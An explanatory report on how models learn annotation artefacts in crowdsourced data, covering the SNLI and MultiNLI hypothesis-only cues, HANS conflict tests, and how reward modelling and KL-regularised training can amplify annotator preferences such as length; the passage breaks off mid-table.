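# How models learn annotation artefacts in crowdsourced data as if they were the task's norms

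## Artefacts, standards and how models are trained on annotated data

An annotation artefact is a regularity in a dataset that comes from how people produced the data and that the dataset's makers did not intend as part of the task. Many datasets used to build language models are produced by annotators, often crowdworkers paid a fixed fee per item, who write, label or compare thousands of short texts. Annotators develop habits as they work, and those habits create regularities in the data. The texts and labels used to train a model don't indicate which regularities the makers intended, so the model may learn to treat an annotator's habit as part of what a correct answer requires.

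A standard example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, conflicts with it, or does neither. Annotators who had to write conflicting sentences often used negation, so words like "no" and "nobody" helped predict the label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) named such patterns "annotation artifacts" and attributed them to how researchers had framed the writing task.

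An artefact's cue is the observable feature that carries it, such as a negation word, length or bold text. The intended standard is what the dataset's makers meant a correct or good answer to be. An artefact can arise without anyone making a mistake. Gururangan and colleagues point out that every example can be correct while the sample as a whole leans towards certain kinds of contradiction.

### Writing examples and choosing between them

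A crowdsourced dataset starts with instructions that describe the task, usually with a few sample items. The researchers post the task on a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where anyone who meets the entry conditions can complete items for a small sum each. Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) describe a fairly typical setup in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*. Their annotators read a passage and wrote two multiple-choice questions about it, with four answers each. The instructions asked for exactly one correct answer, wrong answers that would tempt a careless reader, and little word overlap between answers and passage, and they illustrated these requirements with good and bad sample questions. The basic version cost $1.75 per question, and the researchers aimed to pay at least $15 an hour, which is generous for this kind of work. They also warn that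 crowdsourcing platforms can reward fast work over careful, creative work. Annotators who are paid per item have a strong incentive to reuse any quick way they find of writing acceptable items.

Other annotators only choose between options. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which used both kinds of annotator. About 2,500 people read photo captions and, for each one, wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For about a tenth of the resulting pairs of caption and sentence, four other annotators then picked a label. Choosing is much faster than writing. *Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons* (2021) reports that workers earned $0.02 per comparison, at an estimated eight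 seconds each.

The difference matters because writers' and choosers' habits enter the data in different ways. A writer's habit ends up in the text itself. If the quickest way to write a false caption is to negate the true one, negations become common under one label, and checking the labels won't reveal the problem because the labels are right. A chooser cannot alter the texts but can favour some of them for reasons the researchers never anticipated. *compar:IA* (2026), on a French government service where people compare the answers of two chatbots, notes that some users may not read both answers carefully and may judge by length, tone or formatting. It adds that many such effects are hard to prevent during collection because they reflect tendencies in human judgement rather than labelling errors.

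In some projects, the same people write example answers and rank model outputs. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), about 40 contractors did both for OpenAI's InstructGPT models, ranking four to nine outputs at a time. They took a screening test and had detailed written instructions and a chat room for questions, but they agreed with one another on only 72.6% of comparisons.

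### Twenty sentence pairs and two rules

Suppose a dataset contains twenty pairs of sentences, ten labelled "contradiction" and ten labelled "no contradiction". One pair labelled "contradiction" is "A man is playing a guitar" and "The man is not holding an instrument". One pair labelled "no contradiction" is "Two children are eating lunch" and "The children are having a meal". Because of how the annotators happened to work, all ten contradictions have "not" in the second sentence and none of the other pairs do.

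Two rules now fit the data:

- call a pair a contradiction if the second sentence conflicts with the first;
- call a pair a contradiction if the second sentence contains "not".

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, which for a classifier is usually the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the recorded label. A model that has learned the conflict rule and always gives the right label a probability of 0.99 has a loss of −log(0.99), about 0.01, on every pair. A model that has learned to look for "not", with the same confidence, has the same loss. The loss therefore doesn't favour either model, and adding twenty thousand more pairs of the same sort wouldn't change that.

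An exception breaks the tie. If we replace one of the ten contradictions with one that lacks "not", such as "A man is asleep on a bench" and "The man is running a race", the model that looks for "not" gives 0.01 to the right label on that pair, a loss of 4.6. Its average loss over the twenty pairs rises from 0.01 to 0.24. Real datasets contain exceptions, so ties are seldom perfect. But a model can also learn the cue for most of the items and something else for the rest, and then the exceptions do little to reduce its reliance on the cue.

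When two rules fit the training data equally well, which one a model learns depends on which is easier for it to learn or which it already favours. *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested this with real versions of the toy dataset. In one of its twenty tasks, every training sentence labelled 1 had a main verb ending in "-ing", a grammatical property, and contained the word "the", a superficial one. Sentences labelled 0 had neither. Each test sentence had only one of the two properties. The researchers ran the tasks on versions of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, whose prior training on general text ranged from a million words to about thirty billion. Control tasks checked that each model could learn each property when there was no competing one. Models with little prior training could detect the grammatical property but still generalised by the superficial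 one. Only the version trained on about thirty billion words preferred the grammatical rule with some regularity. A model may therefore be able to apply the intended standard and still not use it, because nothing in training required it.

This problem has in part gone away with larger models. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, gave GPT-3 a prompt with sixteen solved examples in which two features predicted the label equally well, then tested it on items where the features disagreed. One pair of features was the inference relation and the presence of negation words, much as in the toy dataset. On inference and question-answering data, the original GPT-3 tended to rely on shallow features, while a later version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions used the dataset's standard. They suggest that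 instruction training may have exposed the later version to similar tasks. If so, it had learned the usual standard for such datasets during training rather than inferring it from the sixteen examples.

On a task with no such history, two rules can again fit the training data equally well. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on 200 items that each gave two numbers, y − 2 and y + 2, with the answer y. Adding 2 to the first number always gave the right answer, and so did subtracting 2 from the second. Given 17 and 5, however, the first rule yields 19 and the second yields 3, so the model cannot follow both. On such test items it matched the first rule 65.3% of the time and the second 34.7%. When every training item also stated which number to use, and the test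 items did not, the model matched the stated rule only 54.2% of the time for the first number and 51.6% for the second. Stating the rule during training therefore did not reliably determine which one the model learned. These are small artificial tasks, built so that both rules fit the training data exactly, and they show only that the loss can fail to favour one rule over the other. How far this happens in real datasets has to be tested separately.

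### What to look for in a model

"The model learned the artefact" can mean several things, some much easier to establish than others. In the rest of the report, we check each case for three findings, from weakest to strongest.

1. **The model relies on the cue.** Reliance is the use of a cue to predict labels or scores. In the toy dataset, a model relies on "not" if inserting or deleting the word shifts its predictions.
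2. **The model follows the cue when the cue and the intended standard conflict.** A conflict test consists of items where the two point to different answers, such as the man asleep on the bench and running a race. Mere reliance is compatible with using "not" as a helpful hint and dropping it when the sentences plainly call for something else. A model that fails the conflict test doesn't drop it.
3. **The model uses the cue as a criterion for rating other text.** Here the model marks someone else's work. Imagine asking the toy model how good a set of contradictions is, and finding that it scores the ones without "not" lower.

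A common tool for finding annotation artefacts is the hypothesis-only classifier, which predicts the label of an inference pair from the second sentence alone. If it does better than chance, the dataset contains cues that a model could use. This result does not show that a model given both sentences relies on those cues.

A model can get the items in a conflict test wrong because it can't do the task at all. With two labels, a model that is guessing scores about 50%, so a score far below that is better evidence that it is following the cue. Comparing the same items with and without the cue is better still. Gao and colleagues did this with invented medical cases, some of which carried an early suggested diagnosis in training that added no clinical evidence and was right 70% of the time. At test, the ordinarily trained model chose the correct diagnosis from five options in 65.8% of cases without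 a suggestion, and in 37.0% of the same cases with a misleading one. An unreliable cue can evidently still override the clinical evidence. It is less clear how much of the drop comes from this training, since the model, Llama, may have deferred to suggestions beforehand.

Rating is the strongest of the three because the model applies the cue to answers other than its own. Two kinds of model routinely rate answers. A reward model gives each answer a numerical score, which developers use to train other models. A language-model judge picks the better of two answers, often as a cheap substitute for human annotators. Because a reward model only rates, relying on a cue and rating by it are the same thing, so the evidence for a reward model has to come mostly from the conflict test.

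A model that shows all three behaves, as far as outputs go, the way a person does who takes "contradictions contain *not*" to be a rule of the exercise. "Treats as a norm" is shorthand for that behaviour. It attributes no attitude to the model, no sense that a sentence without "not" breaks a rule, and no opinion about what the dataset's makers wanted. (Philosophical accounts of convention and rule-following generally ask for more than matching behaviour.)

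### From preferences to a trained model

Open-ended tasks, such as answering a chatbot user's question, have no correct label, so developers collect preference data, which records which of two answers to the same prompt an annotator preferred. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants saw two answers side by side and marked a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again and favoured the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, but it suggests that many preferences are close calls, where one would expect length or layout to decide the choice.

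Models are trained on little of what annotators could say about their reasons. The contractors for *WebGPT* (2021), a question-answering system with a web browser, assessed answers against an ordered list of criteria that included unsupported claims, whether the answer addressed the core question, coherence and irrelevant material. The developers then trained only on the final overall rating. Training the reward model to predict some of the other ratings as well did not significantly improve accuracy. Preference data can also come from sources other than annotators, and each source can leave its own regularities in the data. Singhal, Xu and colleagues used three datasets in *A Long Way to Go* (2023). One used human judgements, another used upvotes on a technical forum, and the third used pairs that a model had generated under prompts for better and worse answers.

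To turn such records into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a number r, the reward, and sets

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)),

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Equal rewards mean a 50% chance for each answer, a gap of 1 means 73% for the higher one and a gap of 2 means 88%. Put differently, the gap in reward is the logarithm of the odds that an annotator prefers A. Training the reward model means adjusting it to lower the average of −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over the dataset.

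The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes nothing. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization* that it doesn't affect the model that later training aims for either. The tie from the toy dataset is more troublesome, because if the better answer in every pair is also the longer one, a reward for quality and a reward for length can fit the records equally well. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Reward Bias Substitution* that preference data leave the reward underdetermined, so a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one. They define a reward model's reliance on a feature, such as length or politeness, as the feature's weight in the weighted sum of features that best approximates the reward. The weights depend on the collection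 of answers used for the fit, so a reward model may rely little on length in one collection and a good deal in another.

The last stage is policy optimisation, further training of a language model to produce answers that score highly. Left to itself this would push the model towards whatever odd text happens to get the top score, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Write p₀(y) for the probability that the starting model gives to an answer y, and p(y) for the new model's. For each prompt, training tries to maximise

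average of r(y) − β × KL(p ‖ p₀),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p(y) / p₀(y)) over the new model's answers, and β sets how expensive drift is. The best possible solution has a simple form:

p\*(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z,

with Z a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) includes a short proof. Substituting p\* into the objective turns it into β log Z − β × KL(p ‖ p\*). The first term doesn't depend on p, and the divergence in the second is zero when p equals p\* and positive otherwise, so p\* is the only maximum.

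Under this formula, a β below 1 amplifies artefacts in the annotators' choices. Suppose two answers to a prompt are equally good and the starting model is equally likely to give either, but annotators pick the longer one 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. A reward model that fits those odds exactly scores the longer answer higher by log(1.5), about 0.41. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of the longer answer by exp(0.41 / β), which equals 1.5 to the power 1/β. With β = 1, the trained model reproduces the annotators' 60/40 split. With β = 0.1, it gives the longer answer about 58 times as often as the shorter. With β = 0.04, the standard setting used by Singhal and colleagues, the factor would be around 25,000.

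Actual training only approximates the optimum, and developers often stop early, as the *WebGPT* team did by watching the reward score against a budget for drift. But when β is below 1, training still turns a mild lean among annotators into a stronger one in the model, even if the reward model has copied the annotators perfectly. Skipping the separate reward model doesn't avoid this. Rafailov and colleagues' method trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, but it derives from the same Bradley–Terry assumption and has the same optimum.

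## How crowdworkers left the answer in the SNLI and MultiNLI hypotheses

In natural language inference, each example pairs a first sentence, the premise, with a second, the hypothesis, and has one of three labels. "Entailment" means that the hypothesis is true whenever the premise is, "contradiction" means that it is false whenever the premise is true, and "neutral" means that it could be either. In the late 2010s many researchers saw the task as a good test of language understanding, since choosing the right label seems to require working out what both sentences mean. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, quote Yoav Goldberg's remark that solving the task perfectly "entails human level understanding of language". If a model can find the label without reading the premise, the task is a much weaker test of understanding.

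### One premise, three hypotheses

SNLI's premises are captions people wrote for Flickr photos. Bowman and colleagues chose captions partly to make clear whether two sentences refer to the same thing. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" contradict each other only if they are about the same boat, which an annotator can assume when both sentences are supposed to describe one photo.

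The annotators never saw the photos. Their instructions illustrated the three kinds of sentence they had to write with this sample item, for the caption "Two dogs are running through a field":

- definitely true: "There are animals outdoors."
- might be true: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- definitely false: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

These instructions didn't require hypotheses to be hard to classify. A linked FAQ warned against reusing one sentence for many captions, which Bowman and colleagues had seen in a few cases. SNLI has about 570,000 pairs, so its roughly 2,500 annotators wrote about 230 hypotheses each on average, enough to settle into a routine.

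Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, built the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus (MultiNLI) with nearly the same procedure as SNLI. Its premises come from ten genres, including fiction, government documents and telephone calls. The researchers wrote five versions of the instructions, with sample items to suit each genre, and 387 annotators produced 433,000 pairs, an average of more than a thousand each. Only five of the genres appear in the training data. The "matched" test items come from those five and the "mismatched" ones from the other five.

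Crowdworkers wrote one hypothesis per label for every premise, so the three labels are about equally common in both datasets. Always guessing the most common label is therefore right about a third of the time.

### The woman with the bamboo sticks

Gururangan and colleagues open their analysis with an item from SNLI. The premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", and the annotator made three hypotheses from it:

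- **Entailment:** "There are at least three people on a loading dock." The annotator has merged the woman and the two men into "three people", dropping their sex and what they are doing. The vaguer a sentence is, the harder it is for it to be false, and "at least" makes this one safer still.
- **Neutral:** "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family." This repeats part of the premise and adds a motive. Captions rarely give motives, so almost any motive will be possible and unconfirmed.
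- **Contradiction:** "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." Here the annotator took something that the premise implies, that a seller takes money, and put "not" in front of it.

All three are correct answers to the task. But each shortcut leaves a clue in the hypothesis, so a reader who had never seen the premise could make a decent guess at all three labels from "at least", the purpose clause and "not". Gururangan and colleagues' conference poster includes another item, with a premise about an older man in a red cap painting the Golden Gate Bridge. The contradiction is "Nobody wears a cap."

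### Guessing the label without the premise

Gururangan and colleagues tested how often a classifier could guess the label from the hypothesis alone. They trained it with fastText, an off-the-shelf program that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and two-word sequences. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, it labelled 53.9% of the matched items and 52.3% of the mismatched items correctly, compared with about 35% for always guessing the most common label. Two other kinds of classifier produced similar results.

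When Bowman and colleagues introduced SNLI in 2015, their plain recurrent neural network scored 72.2% and their best neural model 77.6%, both using the premise as well as the hypothesis. The plain network scored only about five points higher than a word-counting program that used the hypothesis alone.

The classifier did almost as well on MultiNLI's mismatched items, which come from genres absent from its training data, as on the matched ones. This suggests that most of the cues came from the writing task, since cues from the vocabulary of travel guides or telephone calls would have been of little use on letters and face-to-face conversation.

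Williams and colleagues had already noticed that negation was one of the cues. In MultiNLI's development data, 48% of the examples with negation were contradictions. Their models were slightly more accurate on those examples than on the rest, and they suggested that the models might be using negation to predict the label.

### Words, length and overlap

Gururangan and colleagues looked for telling words with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they had nothing to do with each other:

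PMI(word, label) = log( p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ).

A word that is equally common under all labels scores 0. With three equally common labels, a word that occurs under only one of them gets the maximum score of log 3, or about 1.10. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) counted words in about a quarter of SNLI's training data and found that 93% of the occurrences of "Nobody" were in contradictions, which gives it a score of log(0.93 × 3), or about 1.03.

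This measure overrates rare words. A word that occurs only five times, by chance always in a contradiction, also gets the maximum score. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count before calculating. The rare word then has counts of 105, 100 and 100 under the three labels and scores only about 0.03, so the highest-scoring words are those that strongly favour one label and occur often enough for the pattern to be reliable.

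The highest-ranked words fit the shortcuts in the bamboo item. Entailed hypotheses had general terms such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" where the premise might have had a dog, a guitar or a beach, and vague amounts such as "some" and "at least" in place of exact numbers. Neutral hypotheses added details that the premise didn't mention, such as "tall", "sad", "first" and "favorite", and gave reasons, often with "because". Contradictions had "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing", along with some words that aren't negations. "Sleeping" contradicts almost any activity, and "naked" any description of clothes. "Cat" is probably there because so many of the photos show dogs.

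None of these words alone adds much to a classifier's accuracy. Even "sleeping" occurred only 1,747 times in the 133,629 hypotheses that Proebsting and Poliak counted. Their simple classifier, restricted to the ten most informative words in SNLI, barely beat guessing the most common label. The toy dataset is misleading here because its only cue is "not", whereas SNLI has many modest cues. fastText gets its 67% by combining them.

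The length of a hypothesis also hints at its label. Half of SNLI's neutral hypotheses have nine words or more (counting punctuation marks as words), while 60% of the entailed ones have seven or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with at least twelve words are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailed. Adding a motive to make a hypothesis neutral lengthens it, while leaving out details to make it entailed shortens it. Length was less useful in MultiNLI, and Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the variety of genres blurred the pattern.

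They also suspected that many annotators had written entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words that occur in the premise, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradicting ones. If all three labels are equally common, a hypothesis like this has about a 96% chance of being entailed. A hypothesis-only classifier can't detect this overlap because it doesn't see the premise, so the 67% figure leaves out at least one artefact that a model reading both sentences could use.

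### Did the two dogs cause it?

The sample item in SNLI's instructions closely resembles the data that annotators later wrote. Its entailed hypothesis contains "animals" and "outdoors" and drops the number of dogs. Its neutral one adds a purpose, "to catch a stick". Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the item "likely primed" the annotators. They infer this from the resemblance but did not test it, which would require giving a second group of annotators the same captions with a different sample item and checking whether the words changed.

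Some details support the inference. "Couch", which appears in the sample contradiction, is a strange word to find often in a set of photo captions, yet Proebsting and Poliak counted it 477 times, 81% of them in contradictions. Other patterns must have a different origin, or at least an additional one. Workers could not have taken "nobody" from the sample contradiction, which contains no negation. "Outdoors" would be a natural word for describing these photos whatever the instructions contained, as Gururangan and colleagues acknowledge.

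Proebsting and Poliak later had GPT-4, Llama-2 70B and Mistral 7B write hypotheses for the same captions, using SNLI's instructions with only slight changes for output format. A hypothesis-only classifier built on BERT then got between 86% and 96% of the labels right, compared with 72% on the human-written hypotheses. The models repeated themselves far more than people did, with GPT-4 using "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times.

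Several of the words that gave away the label were in the prompt. In a shorter version of the study, *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) point to "There" in GPT-4's entailments, "catch" in Llama's neutral hypotheses, and "sitting" and "couch" in Mistral's contradictions. "There" was most extreme in Mistral's output, where 99% of its 16,707 occurrences were in entailments. It isn't among the words that give away the label in SNLI, although the human annotators had read the same example, "There are animals outdoors". They seem to have borrowed the example's idea more than its wording.

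This suggests that instructions in general can lead to such patterns, since the language models produced similar ones without being paid per item, which can encourage rushing. It is weaker evidence about the human annotators, because the models may have seen SNLI in training and language models are known to copy features of their prompts. Proebsting and Poliak also used a single prompt, so they too never varied the sample item.

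### Easy and Hard items

fastText could label most hypotheses without the premise, so Gururangan and colleagues tested how much of the success of stronger models came from the same cues. They divided each test set into an Easy set, which held the items fastText had labelled correctly, and a Hard set, which held the rest. They then trained three of the best neural networks of the time on the original training data and scored them on each part.

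| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, Easy | SNLI, Hard | MultiNLI matched, all | MultiNLI matched, Easy | MultiNLI matched, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

Scores on MultiNLI's mismatched items were within a point of those on its matched items. DIIN, the best of the three models, was wrong about four times as often on SNLI's Hard items (27.3%) as on its Easy ones (6.6%).

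Gururangan and colleagues attribute most of the models' success to the Easy items and conclude that the models rely heavily on artefacts. However, two thirds of SNLI's test items are Easy, and by the table's figures they supplied about 72% of DIIN's correct answers, not much more than their share. The difference in error rates is better evidence of reliance, but the items that fastText gets wrong may be harder for reasons unrelated to artefacts, such as unusual wording or labels that people would disagree about.

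The Hard set is also a loose test of how models handle cues that conflict with the correct label. It includes items where the cues point to the wrong label, such as an entailed hypothesis containing "nobody", but also items with no strong cue. FastText scores zero on the set by construction. A model that had learned only the same cues would do very badly, but DIIN got 72.7% right, so it must have been using the premise on many items. The split is evidence that these models had learned something about how the sentences relate but also relied on the cues. Separating the two requires items built for that purpose, which other researchers soon made.

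These scores belong to an earlier generation of models. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) report in *Lost in Inference* that developers of large language models had almost stopped using inference benchmarks; GPT-3 was the only exception they found among major releases. They tested six models from the Llama and Mistral families with a few solved examples in the prompt, and the best reached 80–90% on some of the benchmarks. When they examined 40 MultiNLI items that Llama 3.1 405B had got wrong, every one was open to interpretation to some degree. These results make it implausible that newer models rely mostly on cues such as the word "nobody". However, the ordinary test material still contains the artefacts, so the accuracies can't show how much the models gain from them.

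### Ten datasets, built in three ways

Poliak and colleagues, working at the same time as Gururangan and colleagues, asked whether the problem was limited to datasets in which people write the hypotheses. They trained InferSent, a neural model that normally reads both sentences, on only the hypotheses from ten inference datasets. They sorted the datasets by how researchers had built them. In "elicited" datasets, an annotator wrote the hypothesis. In "judged" datasets, a program supplied the sentence pair and an annotator labelled it. In "recast" datasets, researchers automatically converted data from other language tasks.

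| Dataset | How built | Pairs, approx. | Accuracy without the premise | Commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | elicited | 550,000 | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| MultiNLI (matched) | elicited | 425,000 | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| JOCI | judged | 30,000 | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| SciTail | judged | 25,000 | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| SICK | judged | 10,000 | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| MPE | judged | 10,000 | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| ADD-1 | judged | 5,000 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
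| SPR | recast | 150,000 | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| FN+ | recast | 150,000 | 61.1 | 57.5 |
| DPR | recast | 3,400 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The figures are for test items, except for MultiNLI, where Poliak and colleagues used the development set because the test labels weren't public. On six of the ten datasets, the model did better than always guessing the most common label. On the other four, it gave every item that label.

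The gains relative to the baseline were largest on the two elicited datasets, as one would expect if annotators' writing habits were the main source of cues, but Poliak and colleagues report no general trend by method of construction. Dataset size is also a confound. The four datasets without any gain are the four smallest, with 10,000 pairs or fewer, and a neural model might find nothing in so little data even if the cues were there. SNLI and MultiNLI are also hardly independent cases, since Williams and colleagues modelled MultiNLI on SNLI.

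MPE is a useful comparison for SNLI because both use captions from the same collection of photos. MPE's hypotheses are simplified versions of existing captions, so no annotator had to invent a false one. In SNLI, Poliak and colleagues found that 88% of the hypotheses containing "sleeping" were contradictions, as were all of those containing "Nobody". In MPE, the most frequent word they associated with contradictions was "sitting", and 51% of the hypotheses containing it were contradictions. Seven of the top ten contradiction words in SNLI either described sleep or ruled out people or things ("no", "alone", "empty"). Poliak and colleagues note that the writing task didn't guide annotators towards less obvious contradictions or reward them for finding any. They don't think this makes the datasets invalid, and they point out that participants in studies that collect typical responses also tend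 to give the same ones.

The two recast datasets with gains had different cues. Much of FN+ was made by replacing a word with a supposed paraphrase, and bad replacements could make the sentence ungrammatical, as in "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues checked samples of 50 hypotheses by hand. They found that 88% of those the model had correctly labelled entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it had correctly labelled not entailed. The model may simply have learned that ungrammatical hypotheses are rarely entailed.

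In SPR, the hypotheses state properties of things the premise mentions, and the hypothesis-only model scored 86.6%, higher than the best published result from a system that read both sentences. It correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient", which doesn't require the premise because experts are sentient and campaigns aren't. Poliak and colleagues treat this as a different sort of bias from SNLI's, one that isn't strictly wrong as language understanding even if it bypasses the inference the dataset was meant to test. Either bias can raise a hypothesis-only classifier's score, so finding out whether it has learned an annotator's habit or a fact about the world means looking at the words it uses.

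## What models learned from these inference datasets

A model that reads both sentences could use the same cues as a hypothesis-only classifier or work out how the sentences relate, and either method gives the right label on most items. The best evidence of which method a model has learned comes from conflict tests.

### Same words, different meaning

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test that includes cases where relying on word overlap gives the wrong answer. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right by working out who paid whom, or by assuming that a premise entails any hypothesis made from the premise's words. If the premise is changed to "The judge paid the actor", the second method still gives "entailment", which is wrong.

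The assumption that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words works well on MultiNLI. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs in which the hypothesis used only words from the premise and was entailed, and 261 in which it wasn't. Even these exceptions may do little to discourage a model from using overlap, because in 133 of them the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", and a model could use that as a second cue. McCoy and colleagues conjecture that exceptions would be just as scarce in any inference dataset that crowdworkers wrote in the same way. This fits Gururangan and colleagues' suspicion that many annotators wrote entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. However, only about 0.6% of MultiNLI's training pairs have full overlap, so a model that adopts the assumption has probably also learned from pairs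 with high but incomplete overlap.

The test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), covers three rules, each a special case of the one before. For each rule, the table gives an item on which the rule fails and the accuracy of BERT (a language model Google released in 2018) after training on MultiNLI.

| Rule | Item on which the rule fails | BERT where the rule is right | BERT where the rule is wrong |
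|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent: a premise entails any complete phrase or clause in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." | 98% | 16% |

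The same model scored 84% on MultiNLI's ordinary test items. Three older kinds of model scored between 1% and 11% on the items where a rule fails.

HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and the researchers counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment. A model that guessed at random among its three labels would get about two thirds of the misleading items right. BERT got far fewer right, so it was following the overlap between the sentences rather than guessing.

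The 30,000 HANS items come from templates, and some of the sentences are awkward. McCoy and colleagues tried to make the test fair by ensuring that every noun could plausibly go with every verb, and by using only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training data in each construction the test required. Crowdworkers still found HANS hard, scoring 76% on a sample, compared with 92% on MultiNLI in an earlier study. Three linguists scored 97%. But the crowdworkers did about equally well on entailed items (75%) and non-entailed ones (77%), while nearly all of BERT's errors went in one direction.

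BERT could probably tell apart sentences whose subject and object are swapped, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators", even though it got every inference item of this kind wrong. The same version of BERT had done well on tests of whether verbs agree with their subjects, which require some ability to identify the subject. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model probably had the grammatical information but that the examples in MultiNLI didn't make clear how it bears on inference.

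They then added 30,000 new pairs built like those in HANS to MultiNLI's training data, and BERT got nearly every HANS item right. But when they left some sentence types out of the additions, BERT sometimes learned a new cue. In one run, the additions included passive premises that didn't entail their hypotheses but none that did. After this training, BERT rejected all the entailed passives in HANS, all of which it had previously accepted. The researchers suggest it had learned to treat a passive premise as a sign of non-entailment.

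The original result still holds for BERT. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on finding shortcuts in text classifiers, reports that an ordinarily trained BERT scores 84.6% on MultiNLI but 9.5% on the non-entailed lexical-overlap items, with a spread of almost ten points.

### What a hypothesis-only classifier can't settle

A hypothesis-only classifier misses some cues, such as word overlap. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) presents extreme cases of this in two artificial versions of SNLI.

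In the first version, they made three copies of each pair, gave each copy a different label and replaced its premise with the name of that label. Every hypothesis now occurs equally often with all three labels, so a hypothesis-only classifier can do no better than chance, but a model that sees the premise can read the label directly. A premise-only classifier would reveal this flaw, so the second version splits the label into two code words and puts one in each sentence. If the code words are A to F, then A in the premise means entailment when the hypothesis contains B, contradiction when it contains F, and neutral when it contains D. With C or E in the premise, the meanings of B, D and F rotate. The two sentences together therefore always reveal the label, although either one alone is uninformative.

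Nobody would build a real dataset like that, so they also looked for something similar in the original SNLI. They gave a hypothesis-only classifier one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, which eliminated about 15% of its errors. With the whole premise, the same kind of model reached 88.3%. In one case, adding "camera" to the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" changed the classifier's answer from entailment to contradiction, which was correct. The most similar training examples were mostly contradictions in which a child smiles at a camera.

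Feng and colleagues count this gain as an artefact because the extra noun seems useless to a human reader. I agree about "camera", but some nouns are useful. Knowing that a premise ends in "beach", for example, would help a person a lot in judging a hypothesis set in a kitchen. Some of the 15% may therefore be legitimate inference from very little information. The "camera" case still shows that an item can contain cues even when a hypothesis-only classifier gets it wrong.

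Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, argue that the success of a hypothesis-only classifier doesn't show that a model given the premise ignores it. They compare the models to a person who learns a task from examples that make cheating possible. Although someone who never sees the premises has to cheat, a person who sees the full examples may still learn to do the task properly.

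To test this, they took SNLI items that a simple classifier had labelled correctly and rewrote the premise, without changing the hypothesis, so that a different label became correct. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", the original premise put the girl in a green field, which contradicted the hypothesis, and the new one put her on an ox in the Sahara. One researcher wrote the edits, and the other labelled the new pairs without seeing the intended answer. They made 300 of these items, 50 for each change from one label to another, and used them to test RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, after training it on SNLI.

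| Label before the edit | Label after the edit | RoBERTa's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Entailment | 90% |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 78% |
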